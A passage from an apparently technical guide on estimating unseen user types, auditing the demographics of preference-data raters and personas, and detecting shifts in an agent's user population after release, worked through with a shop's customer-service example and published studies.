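All these estimates assume independent draws. Suppose the shop had instead analysed two conversations from each of 100 customers, and each customer behaved the same way both times. No type would occur only once, so the estimated missing mass would be zero. Chat logs often contain many conversations from the same heavy users, so the developer should count people instead of conversations.

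The developer must also define the types before counting them. Mehri and colleagues' algorithm always makes 500 groups, however varied the users are, so the number of groups with one member would partly reflect the choice of 500. People can change type as they learn to use the agent, which makes an old estimate out of date.

The sample must also come from the right population. If a fifth of the shop's customers never agree to interviews, the 5% applies only to the other four fifths. The true missing mass could be anywhere from 4% to 24%, and more interviews with willing customers would not narrow that range much.

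Labelling errors usually make the estimates too high. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, describe how errors in reading DNA create species that don't exist, most of which appear only once. A language model that sorts customers into types can make similar mistakes. If four of the shop's ten singletons are mislabelled members of common types, correcting them lowers the estimated missing mass from 5% to 3% and Chao1's estimate of unseen types from 10 to 3.6. Deleting all the singletons as noise would be worse, because both estimates would then be zero. Chiu and Chao instead estimate the true number of singletons from the types that occur two, three and four times.

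Splitting types more finely usually raises these estimates, just as it raises the true missing mass. Suppose the shop also records each customer's language and device, and the same 200 customers now form 79 types, of which 44 occur once and 15 twice:

| | Original types | Finer types | Every customer a separate type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types in the sample | 30 | 79 | 200 |
| Singletons | 10 | 44 | 200 |
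| Estimated missing mass | 5% | 22% | 100% |
| Unseen types by Chao1 | 10 | 65 | about 19,800 |

The last figure comes from the version of Chao1 for samples in which no type occurs twice, and depends only on the number of interviews. A developer who reports a missing mass of 5% should also report how they defined the types.

### Combinations of attributes

Even a few demographic variables can divide people into too many groups to sample well. If a developer records sex with 2 values, age with 4, region with 5, education with 4 and computer experience with 5, there are 2 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 800 combinations, or cells. Even if all the cells were equally common, a random sample of 1,000 people would leave about 229 of them empty. A 95% chance of including every cell would require about 7,700 people, and having 96 people in each would require at least 76,800. In reality some cells are much rarer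 than others, which raises all three figures.

Covering every pair of attributes requires fewer people. The pair with the most combinations here has 25, so 2,400 people spread evenly would provide 96 for each combination. Checking only pairs would miss a fault that affects only, say, older people in one region with little computer experience, unless the fault was serious enough to show up in one of the pairs.

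Transport planners have studied this problem because their traffic simulations need a complete artificial population, while travel surveys usually reach 1% to 5% of people. *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (Kim and Bansal, 2022) combined Korean surveys of 1,066,319 people and treated them as the whole population. The 13 attributes used to describe each person allow about 197 million combinations, of which 264,005 occurred. A random 5% sample contained 11.7% of the combinations that occurred, and these accounted for 56.4% of the people. The other 43.6% had combinations that were missing from the sample, so reweighting it could not represent them.

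### Impossible and unsampled combinations

A combination of attributes can be absent from a sample because it can't exist, such as a small child with a driving licence, or because the sample happened to miss it. Planners call the first a structural zero and the second a sampling zero. *Scalable Population Synthesis with Deep Generative Modeling* (2018) warns that there is "no silver bullet" for telling them apart, though developers can write rules to exclude the most obviously impossible combinations. Such rules need care because they can also exclude real people. Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026), in *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*, give a young person in full retirement as an example of an impossible combination, but a few such people surely exist.

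Generative models can fill some of the gaps by learning which attributes go together in the sample and producing new people. Kim and Bansal assumed that real combinations missing from the sample tend to be closer to the sampled ones than impossible combinations are. They used these distances to guide two kinds of neural network, a variational autoencoder and a generative adversarial network. *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* (Tang, Lu and Feng, 2025) used the same surveys to train a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records.

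| | Real people whose combination is included | Generated people whose combination is real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% sample alone | 56.4% | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial network | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| Diffusion model | 83.8% | 81.1% |

The diffusion model recovered about 63% of the people the sample had missed, but almost a fifth of the people it generated had combinations that never occurred in the surveys. Each model also generated more than a million people, about 20 times the size of its training sample. A developer who needs 1,000 personas could include at most 1,000 of the 264,005 combinations, however good the generator is.

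Abbasi and colleagues ran a similar test with a Montreal survey of 162,588 people and seven attributes. A 1% sample contained 628 of the 4,282 combinations, and those 628 accounted for 78.2% of the people. Their four generators recovered between 60% and 71% of the missing combinations, or 48% to 58% when each combination also had to be common enough to count. Between 90% and 94% of the generated people had combinations found in the full survey.

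The "full" survey reached only about 4% of the region's population, so some of the combinations in the remaining 6% to 10% probably belong to residents whom nobody surveyed. Kim and Bansal similarly criticize earlier work that treated every combination absent from a modest survey as impossible. A developer who deletes unfamiliar personas on the same assumption would remove some real kinds of user from the training population.

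Even when a generator correctly infers that some 70-year-old students live alone and cycle to class, a language model still has to invent how they behave, as it does for the census-based personas described earlier.

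## Demographic audits of preference data and personas

A demographic audit compares the people who supplied preference data, or the personas used in their place, with the people who will use the agent. It is easier than most of the measurements in earlier sections because censuses record age, sex and education but not traits such as impatience. Developers audit demographic groups mainly because they expect the groups to want different things from an agent, and the evidence for that is mixed.

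### An audit step by step

Suppose the shop hires 100 raters, who make 4,000 choices between pairs of replies, and trains a reward model on the results. The audit starts by naming the target population, which here is the shop's customers. The shop should therefore compare the raters with its own customer survey. A national census would be a poor substitute unless the customers resemble the whole country.

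The shop then asks the raters about themselves, using the same categories as the survey. It should choose attributes that could plausibly affect which reply a person prefers. It should include dialect, for example, because reward models can penalise it, as a later section describes. The table shows the comparison for age only.

| | Share of customers | Raters | Comparisons | Weight per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
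| Under 35 | 30% | 60 | 3,000 | 0.5 |
| 35 to 54 | 40% | 30 | 900 | 1.33 |
| 55 and over | 30% | 10 | 100 | 3 |

The oldest group makes up 30% of customers and 10% of raters, but it produced only 2.5% of the comparisons because its members worked more slowly. Reward model training normally weights every comparison equally, so the group is underrepresented in the training data by a factor of 12, while an audit that counted only people would report a factor of 3.

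To correct it, the shop divides each group's share of customers by its share of raters, which gives the weights in the last column. It then divides each rater's weight by the number of comparisons that rater made, so that fast workers don't count for more. A comparison by one of the oldest raters has a weight of 3/10, or 0.3, and one by a rater under 35 has 0.5/50, or 0.01.

The effective sample size, introduced earlier as a percentage, shows what this correction costs. For n raters with weights w₁ to wₙ, it is

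effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The 100 raters' weights add up to 100 and the squared weights add up to 158.3, so the effective sample size is 100²/158.3, or about 63 raters. The same formula applied to the 4,000 comparisons gives an effective sample size of 903, but repeated choices by one person aren't independent, so 63 is the better measure of how much evidence there is about what customers prefer.

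Even the figure of 63 overstates how precisely the sample represents the oldest group. Ten people now determine 30% of the result, and an estimate for that group alone has a margin of error of up to 31 percentage points. The shop would do better to hire more older raters.

Matching several attributes one at a time can also hide a gap. If half the customers are women and half are over 45, a pool of 50 younger women and 50 older men matches both figures but includes no older women.

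The formula also assumes that raters judge independently. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that the judgments of people who label distressing material under the same working conditions may drift in the same direction. They have no data yet, but even a weak effect would make the average rating much less precise. If the errors of 100 equally weighted raters had a pairwise correlation of 0.05, their average would be only about as precise as that of 17 independent raters.

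### Rater pools with published figures

OpenAI sent the roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors an anonymous demographic survey, but only 19 replied, so nobody can audit the other half of the pool. About three-quarters of those who replied were under 35.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's early preference data came from 115 raters, 28 of whom made most of the 169,352 comparisons. Those 28 averaged more than 3,000 comparisons each. If raters are weighted by how many comparisons they made, the effective sample size is at most about 85 people, or at most about 43 if the 28 made 80% of the comparisons.

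Later datasets were designed with audits in mind. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey and then had about six conversations with chatbots, rating up to four answers side by side on a slider. Two samples roughly match the British and American censuses on age, ethnicity and gender. For other countries, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 national studies, with quotas to keep the number of participants from each world region similar. The pool still contains too many white, Western and educated people, and everybody in it speaks English.

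Zhang, Milli and colleagues work mainly at Meta, and their own dataset, Community Alignment, covers five countries. The table compares the three.

| | Anthropic's early data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
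| Raters in samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | none | 473 | 2,215 |

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also described how they missed their recruitment targets. They gave a recruitment company the mix of age, gender, education and ethnicity they wanted for each country, and the company mostly invited the right people, but many of them didn't take part. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. All instructions were in English, even for raters who judged answers in Hindi or Portuguese, which probably kept out people with less education. The researchers ran a second round aimed at the missing groups, then selected a balanced subset in each country.

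| | Raters | Balanced subset | Men, before and after | Aged 55 or over, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 69%, 54% | 4%, 6% |
| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 56%, 53% | 8%, 8% |
| United States | 672 | 350 | 55%, 55% | 12%, 18% |
| Italy | 531 | 290 | 56%, 53% | 9%, 16% |
| France | 505 | 225 | 50%, 49% | 8%, 17% |

Balancing removed 1,388 people, almost two in five. It didn't correct for education, which the researchers gave up trying to match. About three-quarters of the people in the balanced American and Indian subsets are graduates.

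Whether a subset counts as balanced also depends on the target population. India's subset qualifies with only 6% of raters aged 55 or over because the target was the country's users of generative AI, not all its adults. That target is reasonable for an assistant that will serve the same users, but a developer who hopes to attract older people would be training on data that includes too few of them.

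Community Alignment is a research dataset, and its raters may differ from those behind companies' commercial models. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) note in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* that few public preference datasets record enough about their raters for anyone to check representation. Coyne (2026) finds in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that technical reports often explain only partly, or not at all, why developers chose their raters.

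### A panel chosen by lot

Sana and colleagues tested whether a more representative pool of raters produces a different model. They used sortition, the method of choosing members by lot, within quotas, that citizens' assemblies use. Their quotas matched American adults on seven attributes, including religion, marital status and employment, and each group's share could be up to 10% above or below its target. The largest panel that PRISM's raters could fill under these rules had 145 seats, of which a group that makes up 20% of the population would get 27 to 31.

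Such strict quotas can't protect very small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population would need between 1.3 and 1.6 seats, and there is no whole number in that range. The researchers set no quotas for people who answered "other" or "prefer not to say".

Many panels satisfy the quotas, so the algorithm gives each possible panel a probability, chosen to make the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible. Sana and colleagues trained one model on a single panel drawn from this lottery and another on all the raters, weighting each rater by their chance of selection. For comparison, they trained a third model on all of PRISM without weights and a fourth on the raters whom PRISM marks as its representative American sample. All four started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

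The evaluation used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times in random order. The last column of the table gives the average number of rivals, out of four, that each model beat.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs of answers | Passes through the data | Rivals beaten |
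|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, and the weighted model beat it 52.0% of the time (95% interval: 50.6% to 53.4%). The order was the same for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, though the differences were smaller.

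Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback moves a model towards the values of a representative public. The choice of raters clearly changed the model's behaviour, but the experiment gives only weak evidence that representativeness was the reason. They prove that training with the lottery weights has the same objective, on average, as training on a panel drawn from the lottery. The weighted pool also has an effective sample size of at least 145. (The weights sum to 145 and none exceeds 1, so their squares sum to at most 145.) If representation explained the panel's success, the weighted pool should have done about as well, but it captured only a small part of the gain.

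Something else about the panel must have helped. The less data a model had, the higher it ranked, and the panel's model was trained on each pair about 20 times. When the researchers shortened its training so that its parameters changed about as much as the other models' did, it still came first, by a slightly smaller margin. But that run still made more than 12 passes through the data. The researchers also drew only one panel, so luck may have played a part. The study lacks a comparison with a set of models trained on 145 raters chosen at random, without quotas.

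Even the weighted pool's 2-point advantage has two possible causes, because the weights also gave every rater equal influence, regardless of how many pairs they supplied. The unweighted model did not correct for this.

Finally, only 56 of the 145 panel members took part in PRISM's American study, so a seat meant for a married Protestant pensioner from Ohio could go to one from Leeds. The researchers call this a practical compromise, but it is harmless only if the quotas capture what matters about people's preferences.

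### How well groups predict preferences

Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this assumption for countries. Through the polling company YouGov, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four answers to each. Most sets of answers varied along one of two scales that distinguish cultures in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which emphasize security, to self-expression values.

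People within each country differed widely on both scales, but the five countries had similar distributions. The researchers suggest that requests for travel tips or a wedding toast don't involve the issues that divide countries in the original poll, such as religion and abortion. For requests like these, a pool with the right number of Italians would not match people's preferences much better than a pool with none. Getting the nationalities right might matter much more for questions about politics.

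Studies of other rating tasks also find modest demographic effects. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that raters' demographics affected labels for English and Spanish tweets far less than the tweets' content did. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier model whose predictions of individual ratings were better than those based on the text alone, but adding the raters' demographics did not improve them. The paper tests whether a model designed around demographic groups can do better.

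In PRISM, people from very different backgrounds often asked the same things, but their ratings still differed. For example, one cluster of conversations about whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious people. Model rankings also varied by region, with one Llama model ranking seven places lower among people in Asia than overall and a Mistral model ranking seven places higher among people in Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were noisy, so differences between small regional groups may be partly due to chance.

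The mix of raters still matters, and demographic weights can correct an average even when demographics predict individual preferences poorly. Suppose half the shop's customers are older, and 60% of older customers but only 40% of younger ones prefer formal replies. Age then explains just 4% of the variation in this preference, and guessing each customer's preference from their age would be right 60% of the time. Yet a pool made up entirely of younger raters would put support for formal replies at 40% instead of 50%, and hiring 10,000 more of them wouldn't correct the error.

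PRISM contains evidence of such effects. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 people, selected the chatbot that group rated highest on average, and measured how much others liked it. When the 100 were all American men, the American sample as a whole tended to like the selected chatbot less than when the 100 were drawn at random from that sample.

### Personas described by demographics

Personas have to represent individuals, so the weak link between demographics and preferences is a bigger problem for them. Researchers also describe personas poorly. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 papers that used personas with language models, all published at leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 43% targeted an undifferentiated general population. About half (30) named no demographic attribute of their personas in the main text, and only 35% discussed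 whether the personas were representative.

Gender appeared in 25 papers, age in 19, disability in 5 and sexual orientation in 3. A third of the papers reused an existing persona collection unchanged. The studies that target a general population fail the first step of an audit because they name no specific population to compare the personas with. Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist that begins with the task and the target population, then covers where the personas came from, whether they reflect real users, and whether other researchers can obtain the full set.

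PERSONA, the collection of 1,586 fictional Americans described earlier, does much better on these points. Its profiles come from census data and include details such as an age of 73, Filipino ethnicity and extremely high openness. An audit would therefore find that PERSONA matches the census well, but the census doesn't record preferences, so a language model had to infer what someone with these traits would like.

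In the example of formal replies, the language model might make every older persona prefer formal replies and every younger one prefer informal ones. Overall support for formal replies would still be 50%, as among real customers, and the demographics would still be right. But age would explain all the variation in preference instead of 4% of it, and no persona would represent the 40% of older customers who prefer informal replies. To detect this, a developer would have to compare the amount of disagreement within each group of personas with the amount among real people in that group.

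Some evidence suggests that language models imitate groups badly. In a 2023 study, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center polls to compare models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models' views differed substantially from those of most groups, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group didn't remove the mismatch. The groups whose views the models reflected worst included people over 65 and widowed people. The tested models are now old, so the size of the mismatch may have changed.

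Adding real survey answers to a persona may help less than it seems. PRISM's participants said in advance how important they found qualities such as creativity or factual accuracy, but these statements correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular responses.

### Preferences that none of the answers satisfies

Even a perfectly representative pool of raters can only choose among the answers it sees. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, a religious rater still has to pick one, and the data will record a preference for secular comfort.

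Sets of answers from language models often leave out some values, because the models tend to give similar answers. The researchers drew sets of four answers from each of 21 models, generating each answer independently, as is usual. On average, only 15% of sets included at least one answer with traditional values, and 30% included at least one with survival values. Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

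A further experiment tested what a model can learn from each kind of data. In place of human raters, it used a GPT-4o judge that always chose the answer closest to a given set of values. After training for traditional values on answers from one model, a small Llama model was more traditional than before in 49% of comparisons, where 50% means no change. The figure was 56% with answers from 21 different models and 81% with the deliberately varied answers. Because the judge always chose the most traditional answer available, no change to the rater pool could have fixed the single-model dataset.

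The paper's best-known figure, that the models' answers in English match only 41% of human preferences, needs more caution. The researchers calculated people's scores after excluding every choice of the ordinary Llama answer in each set. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% expected by chance. The models' usual style is therefore more popular than the 41% suggests. The gap doesn't disappear, though, because many people still leaned towards survival values when the researchers included those choices.

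A simple check is to let raters say that none of the answers is what they wanted. In a smaller study before the survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues invited people who felt this way to describe a better answer. They recruited about 200 people in each country, which many developers could afford.

Another approach is to audit the content of the data instead of the raters. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 texts from Anthropic's early data with the main value each expressed. This was information seeking in 37% of the texts, wisdom and knowledge in 31%, and justice and rights in 3%. These shares show which subjects the raters had a chance to judge, but little about what they preferred, because Obi and colleagues counted both the answers that raters chose and those they rejected.

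### Raters as evidence and as authority

How much a demographic audit matters depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning their decision counts because they represent the people affected, whether or not the designers agree with it.

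If raters are an extension of the designers, they should be people who can predict what the designers would say, and a demographic audit is irrelevant. It is also irrelevant when raters provide evidence about facts, because they should then be chosen for expertise, such as doctors for a medical question. When raters provide evidence about a community's views, they should be a representative sample, as in an opinion poll. If raters are meant to have authority to decide, Coyne thinks they must be selected randomly or representatively, and the company must have agreed to accept their decisions.

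The last two roles both call for representative raters, but the acceptable ways to repair a gap differ. If the purpose is to gather evidence about a community, a developer can do as a pollster would, giving ten older raters three times the weight and reporting a wider margin of error. If the purpose is to give people a say, reweighting doesn't give one to the older customers who were never asked. Simulated raters such as PERSONA's might provide evidence about a community, but it is hard to see how they could have authority, since nobody chose them and they don't belong to any community.

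The roles also call for different quality checks. Many developers drop raters who disagree with the designers or with other raters. That makes sense if there is a correct answer, but if the raters represent a divided public, it removes the people the audit was supposed to protect. Community Alignment instructed raters to use only their own opinion, and mostly removed people for inattention or poor explanations, not for unusual choices.

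Kirk and colleagues found that a panel can choose well for a population on average and still disadvantage a minority. A chatbot chosen by 100 white Americans suited the American sample as a whole at least as well as one chosen by 100 representative people, but it left non-white participants worse off. No panel could have found a chatbot that suited everybody, since even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice when it appeared with three others.

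### Ratings that may not be preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't express a preference at all, so developers should check for this before they worry about whose preferences they have. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later.

Some people in PRISM rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests are, scores differed by that much in 36% of pairs, though the requests in each pair were less alike. One rater gave two differently worded requests for help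 with sabotaging a nuclear reactor scores of 100 and 0.

Less consistent raters also judged requests to be less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing these raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by recruiting different groups.

Parts of this argument have good replies. PRISM's participants saw up to four answers at once, so the same greeting may deserve a higher score beside worse answers than beside better ones. Preference training normally uses only the order of the answers within a set. Sana and colleagues, for instance, never compare PRISM scores from different turns. A rater whose scores vary from one conversation to the next may still choose consistently between two answers on the same screen.

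The result about harm has another possible explanation. A rater who uses the whole scale has more room to be inconsistent than one who scores every request at 100. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore favour strict ones, whether or not their judgements are better. If so, a developer who filtered raters this way would unintentionally adopt a stricter standard of harm.

Another reply is that random inconsistency averages out over many raters. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency doesn't average out if it leans in one direction, as it seems to in the harm ratings. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves a trained model. They also accept that many ordinary comparisons, where one answer is plainly better, probably reflect real preferences.

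The problem is probably worst for questions about values, where developers also most want a representative pool. Developers could gauge how serious it is by showing a small share of the comparisons to the same raters twice. In the shop's case, 200 repeats would add 5% to the cost. If the oldest raters reversed half of their choices the second time, giving those choices a weight of 0.3 would mostly amplify noise.

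## Detecting unfamiliar users after release

After release, the developer can compare current users with the reference sample, or with real users from a period when the developer had checked that the agent worked well. If current users differ from that baseline, the training population may no longer cover them. A training population of simulated users makes a poor baseline because classifiers can already tell simulated users from real ones more than 90% of the time, so a direct test would raise an alarm every day.

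### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a relative of the energy distance used for the Lunar Lander players. Its inputs are two samples of users, each described by numbers, and a function that gives the similarity of any two users. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use

similarity = exp(−d²/σ)

where d is the distance between the two users and σ is the median distance between all pairs. The statistic is

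MMD² = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose four of the shop's earlier customers write 3, 4, 5 and 6 words per message, and four current ones write 9, 10, 11 and 12. The median distance is 4. The average similarity is 0.53 within each sample and 0.01 between them, so MMD² is about 1.04.

To find out whether chance could produce an MMD² of 1.04, the developer pools the eight customers, divides them at random into two groups of four, and calculates MMD² again. If nothing has changed, the real division is as likely as any other. Of the 70 possible divisions, only the real one and the same one with the groups swapped reach 1.04. That is 2.9%, so the test raises an alarm at the 5% level.

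With larger samples, the developer tries a random selection of divisions. With 99 divisions, the test raises an alarm if the real value is among the five highest of the 100 values. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains that this procedure keeps false alarms at the chosen rate even in small samples. The test produces a p-value and a decision but doesn't identify which users are different.

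### The classifier two-sample test

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. The developer labels each user "earlier" or "current", trains the classifier on half of each sample, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two populations are the same, accuracy should be close to 50%.

The threshold comes from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With 100 held-out users from each sample, the classifier has to label at least 113 of the 200 correctly (56.5%) to raise an alarm at the 5% level. With 1,000 from each, 51.9% is enough. Accuracy therefore has to be judged against the sample size, and *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) warns against confusing accuracy with a p-value. High accuracy can also mislead. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances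 for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) points out that small differences in many features can add up to surprisingly high accuracy.

This test has a practical advantage over MMD because the classifier scores every user, so the developer can read the conversations of the people it most confidently labels as current.

### Which detectors work

Rabanser and colleagues compared detectors on sets of small images, which they altered by adding noise, rotating images or removing some or all examples of one kind. Besides MMD and the classifier, they tested one feature at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which finds the largest difference between the shares of the two samples that fall below the same value. To allow for many tests, they divided the 5% threshold by the number of features (the Bonferroni correction). The table shows how often each approach detected a change, using the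 best set of features for KS and for MMD.

| | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, one feature at a time | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The simplest method did best, to the researchers' surprise. The classifier needed more data, partly because it uses half for training.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested detectors on census records with 14 features, after adding up to 20 years to people's ages. KS again gave the best balance between detecting changes and avoiding false alarms, but the classifier did better than MMD. KS raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with a change and a classifier on up to 46%, while MMD with default settings missed nearly every change. The population stability index, a measure common in banking, raised false alarms on all 30 days when each day's sample had 50 people,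 but on only one or two days when it had 200. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. Without a correction, 14 tests a day should have produced a false alarm on about 15 of the 30 days, but KS produced fewer than one, so the "uncorrected" version may already have included a correction.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026) provide more relevant evidence for conversational agents in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They trained small language models on some of WildChat's English prompts and tested them on prompts from later months, other groups of users or other places. The user groups differed in when people first appeared and how often they wrote. In each test, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of a second model, trained on prompts from the test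 setting. MAUVE measures the similarity of two sets of texts on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | MAUVE similarity | Comparisons lost to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | – |
| Later months | 0.54 | 44% |
| Other user groups | 0.61 | 87% |
| Other places | 0.05 | 88% |

MAUVE separated all three kinds of change from random variation. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, stayed closer to its level for random samples, so a developer shouldn't rely on it to detect these changes.

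The size of a change did not reliably predict its harm. Other user groups wrote prompts slightly more similar to the training data than later months did, but the losses for those groups were twice as high. The study design may explain part of this. The comparison model for later months had trained on all months up to the test month, so its training data came partly from the same period as that of the model it was compared with. The comparison models for user groups and places had trained on entirely different people's prompts.

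### Why small groups go unnoticed

Suppose a new group makes up 2% of the shop's users and differs from everyone else by three standard deviations on one feature. The average of that feature moves by only 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 standard deviations. To detect a difference of δ standard deviations with 80% probability at the 5% level, each sample needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

users, which is about 4,400 here. If the developer tests 50 features with a Bonferroni correction, the number rises to about 9,500.

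Experiments also show that detectors are more likely to miss changes that affect only a small part of the data. With 1,000 images, the best method in Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected 84% of changes that affected every image but 54% of those that affected one image in ten. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) found that common detectors detected changes in a subgroup only when it made up a large part of the data.

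A test of extreme values needs fewer people. If the feature follows a bell curve, about 0.13% of ordinary users and half of the new group are more than three standard deviations above the average. The new group raises the share of all users above that line to 1.1%, which the developer can detect with about 1,000 users per sample. But the developer has to know which feature to check and in which direction.

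Clustering doesn't require that knowledge. The developer can pool 1,000 earlier and 1,000 current users and sort them into 500 groups by behaviour, as Mehri and colleagues did with real and simulated users. A group with 15 current users and no earlier ones would arise by chance about once in 16,000 times, which passes the Bonferroni threshold of one in 10,000. The test will probably find the 20 or so new customers if the algorithm puts them all in one group, but probably not if it spreads them over five groups or mixes them with ordinary customers. Assigning current users to the old groups is riskier, because every newcomer then joins the nearest group, however far away it is.

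Subgroup scans check for changes in groups defined by recorded attributes, such as "new customers on a phone". *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) introduces DriftInspector, which tests each subgroup for change and performed well even when the change affected a small part of the population. It was at least 100 times faster than running other detectors on each subgroup. SHIFT, the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), looks for sufficiently large subgroups in which performance has fallen sharply, then tests possible explanations. A developer can act on the results of a scan, but a scan can't find a group that no recorded attribute describes. It also needs a correction for the number of subgroups, since testing 200 of them at the 5% level gives about ten false alarms per scan.

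### Testing every day

When nothing has changed, a test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily runs. Somebody has to investigate each alarm, so *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) argues that developers must be able to set an acceptable false alarm rate in advance.

Sequential tests accumulate evidence over time and keep the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) builds such a test for a rise in a model's errors, using a martingale, which works like a series of bets. If the shop accepts a failure rate of 10%, it can start a score at 1, double it after each failure and multiply it by 8/9 after each success. As long as the failure rate is at most 10%, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it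 ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the shop keeps watching. If the failure rate doubles to 20%, the score typically reaches 20 after about 70 conversations.

An overall score can still miss a small group. Suppose a new group makes up 2% of users, and the agent fails with 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. The overall failure rate is then 11.4%, and at that rate this score tends to shrink. The shop would need a separate score for each group it wants to protect, with the 5% divided among them.

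The shop also has to know which conversations failed. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with estimated ones and adjusts the threshold to control false alarms. This works if the estimates still reflect the agent's errors when unfamiliar people arrive, but a developer has the least reason to trust the estimates in that situation.

### Unfamiliar individuals

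A per-user novelty score measures how unusual one person is. A simple version is the distance from a user to the fifth-nearest person in the reference sample. To set a threshold, the developer calculates the same score for real users held out of that sample, then flags any user who scores above the 99th percentile of that held-out group.

If the shop has 10,000 customers a day, this rule flags about 100 of them even when nothing has changed, so one flagged customer is no evidence of a new population. The daily number of flags is more informative. If a new group makes up 2% of customers and half of its members exceed the threshold, the count rises to about 198, far outside normal variation. However, the count can miss a large change in the mix of familiar kinds of customers. If the share who change their minds grows from 15% to 40%, the novelty scores may hardly change.

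Simple detectors may be enough. In *Text-ADBench* (2025), deep-learning methods did no better than simple ones, such as measuring distance to the nearest neighbours, when both used a language model's numerical representations of texts. However, the benchmark tests detection of unusual texts, and one unusual message isn't enough to show that a user is unfamiliar.

### Recognising a partner within one interaction

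An agent that has learned several responses needs to work out early whether any of them suits its partner. Many agents keep a list of partner types and update the probability of each after every move. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out that these probabilities only compare the types with one another, so they can't show whether any type is right. Suppose type A gave each of a partner's first seven moves a probability of 10% and type B gave each 5%. An agent that began with no preference would now be 99% sure of type A, although neither type predicted the moves well.

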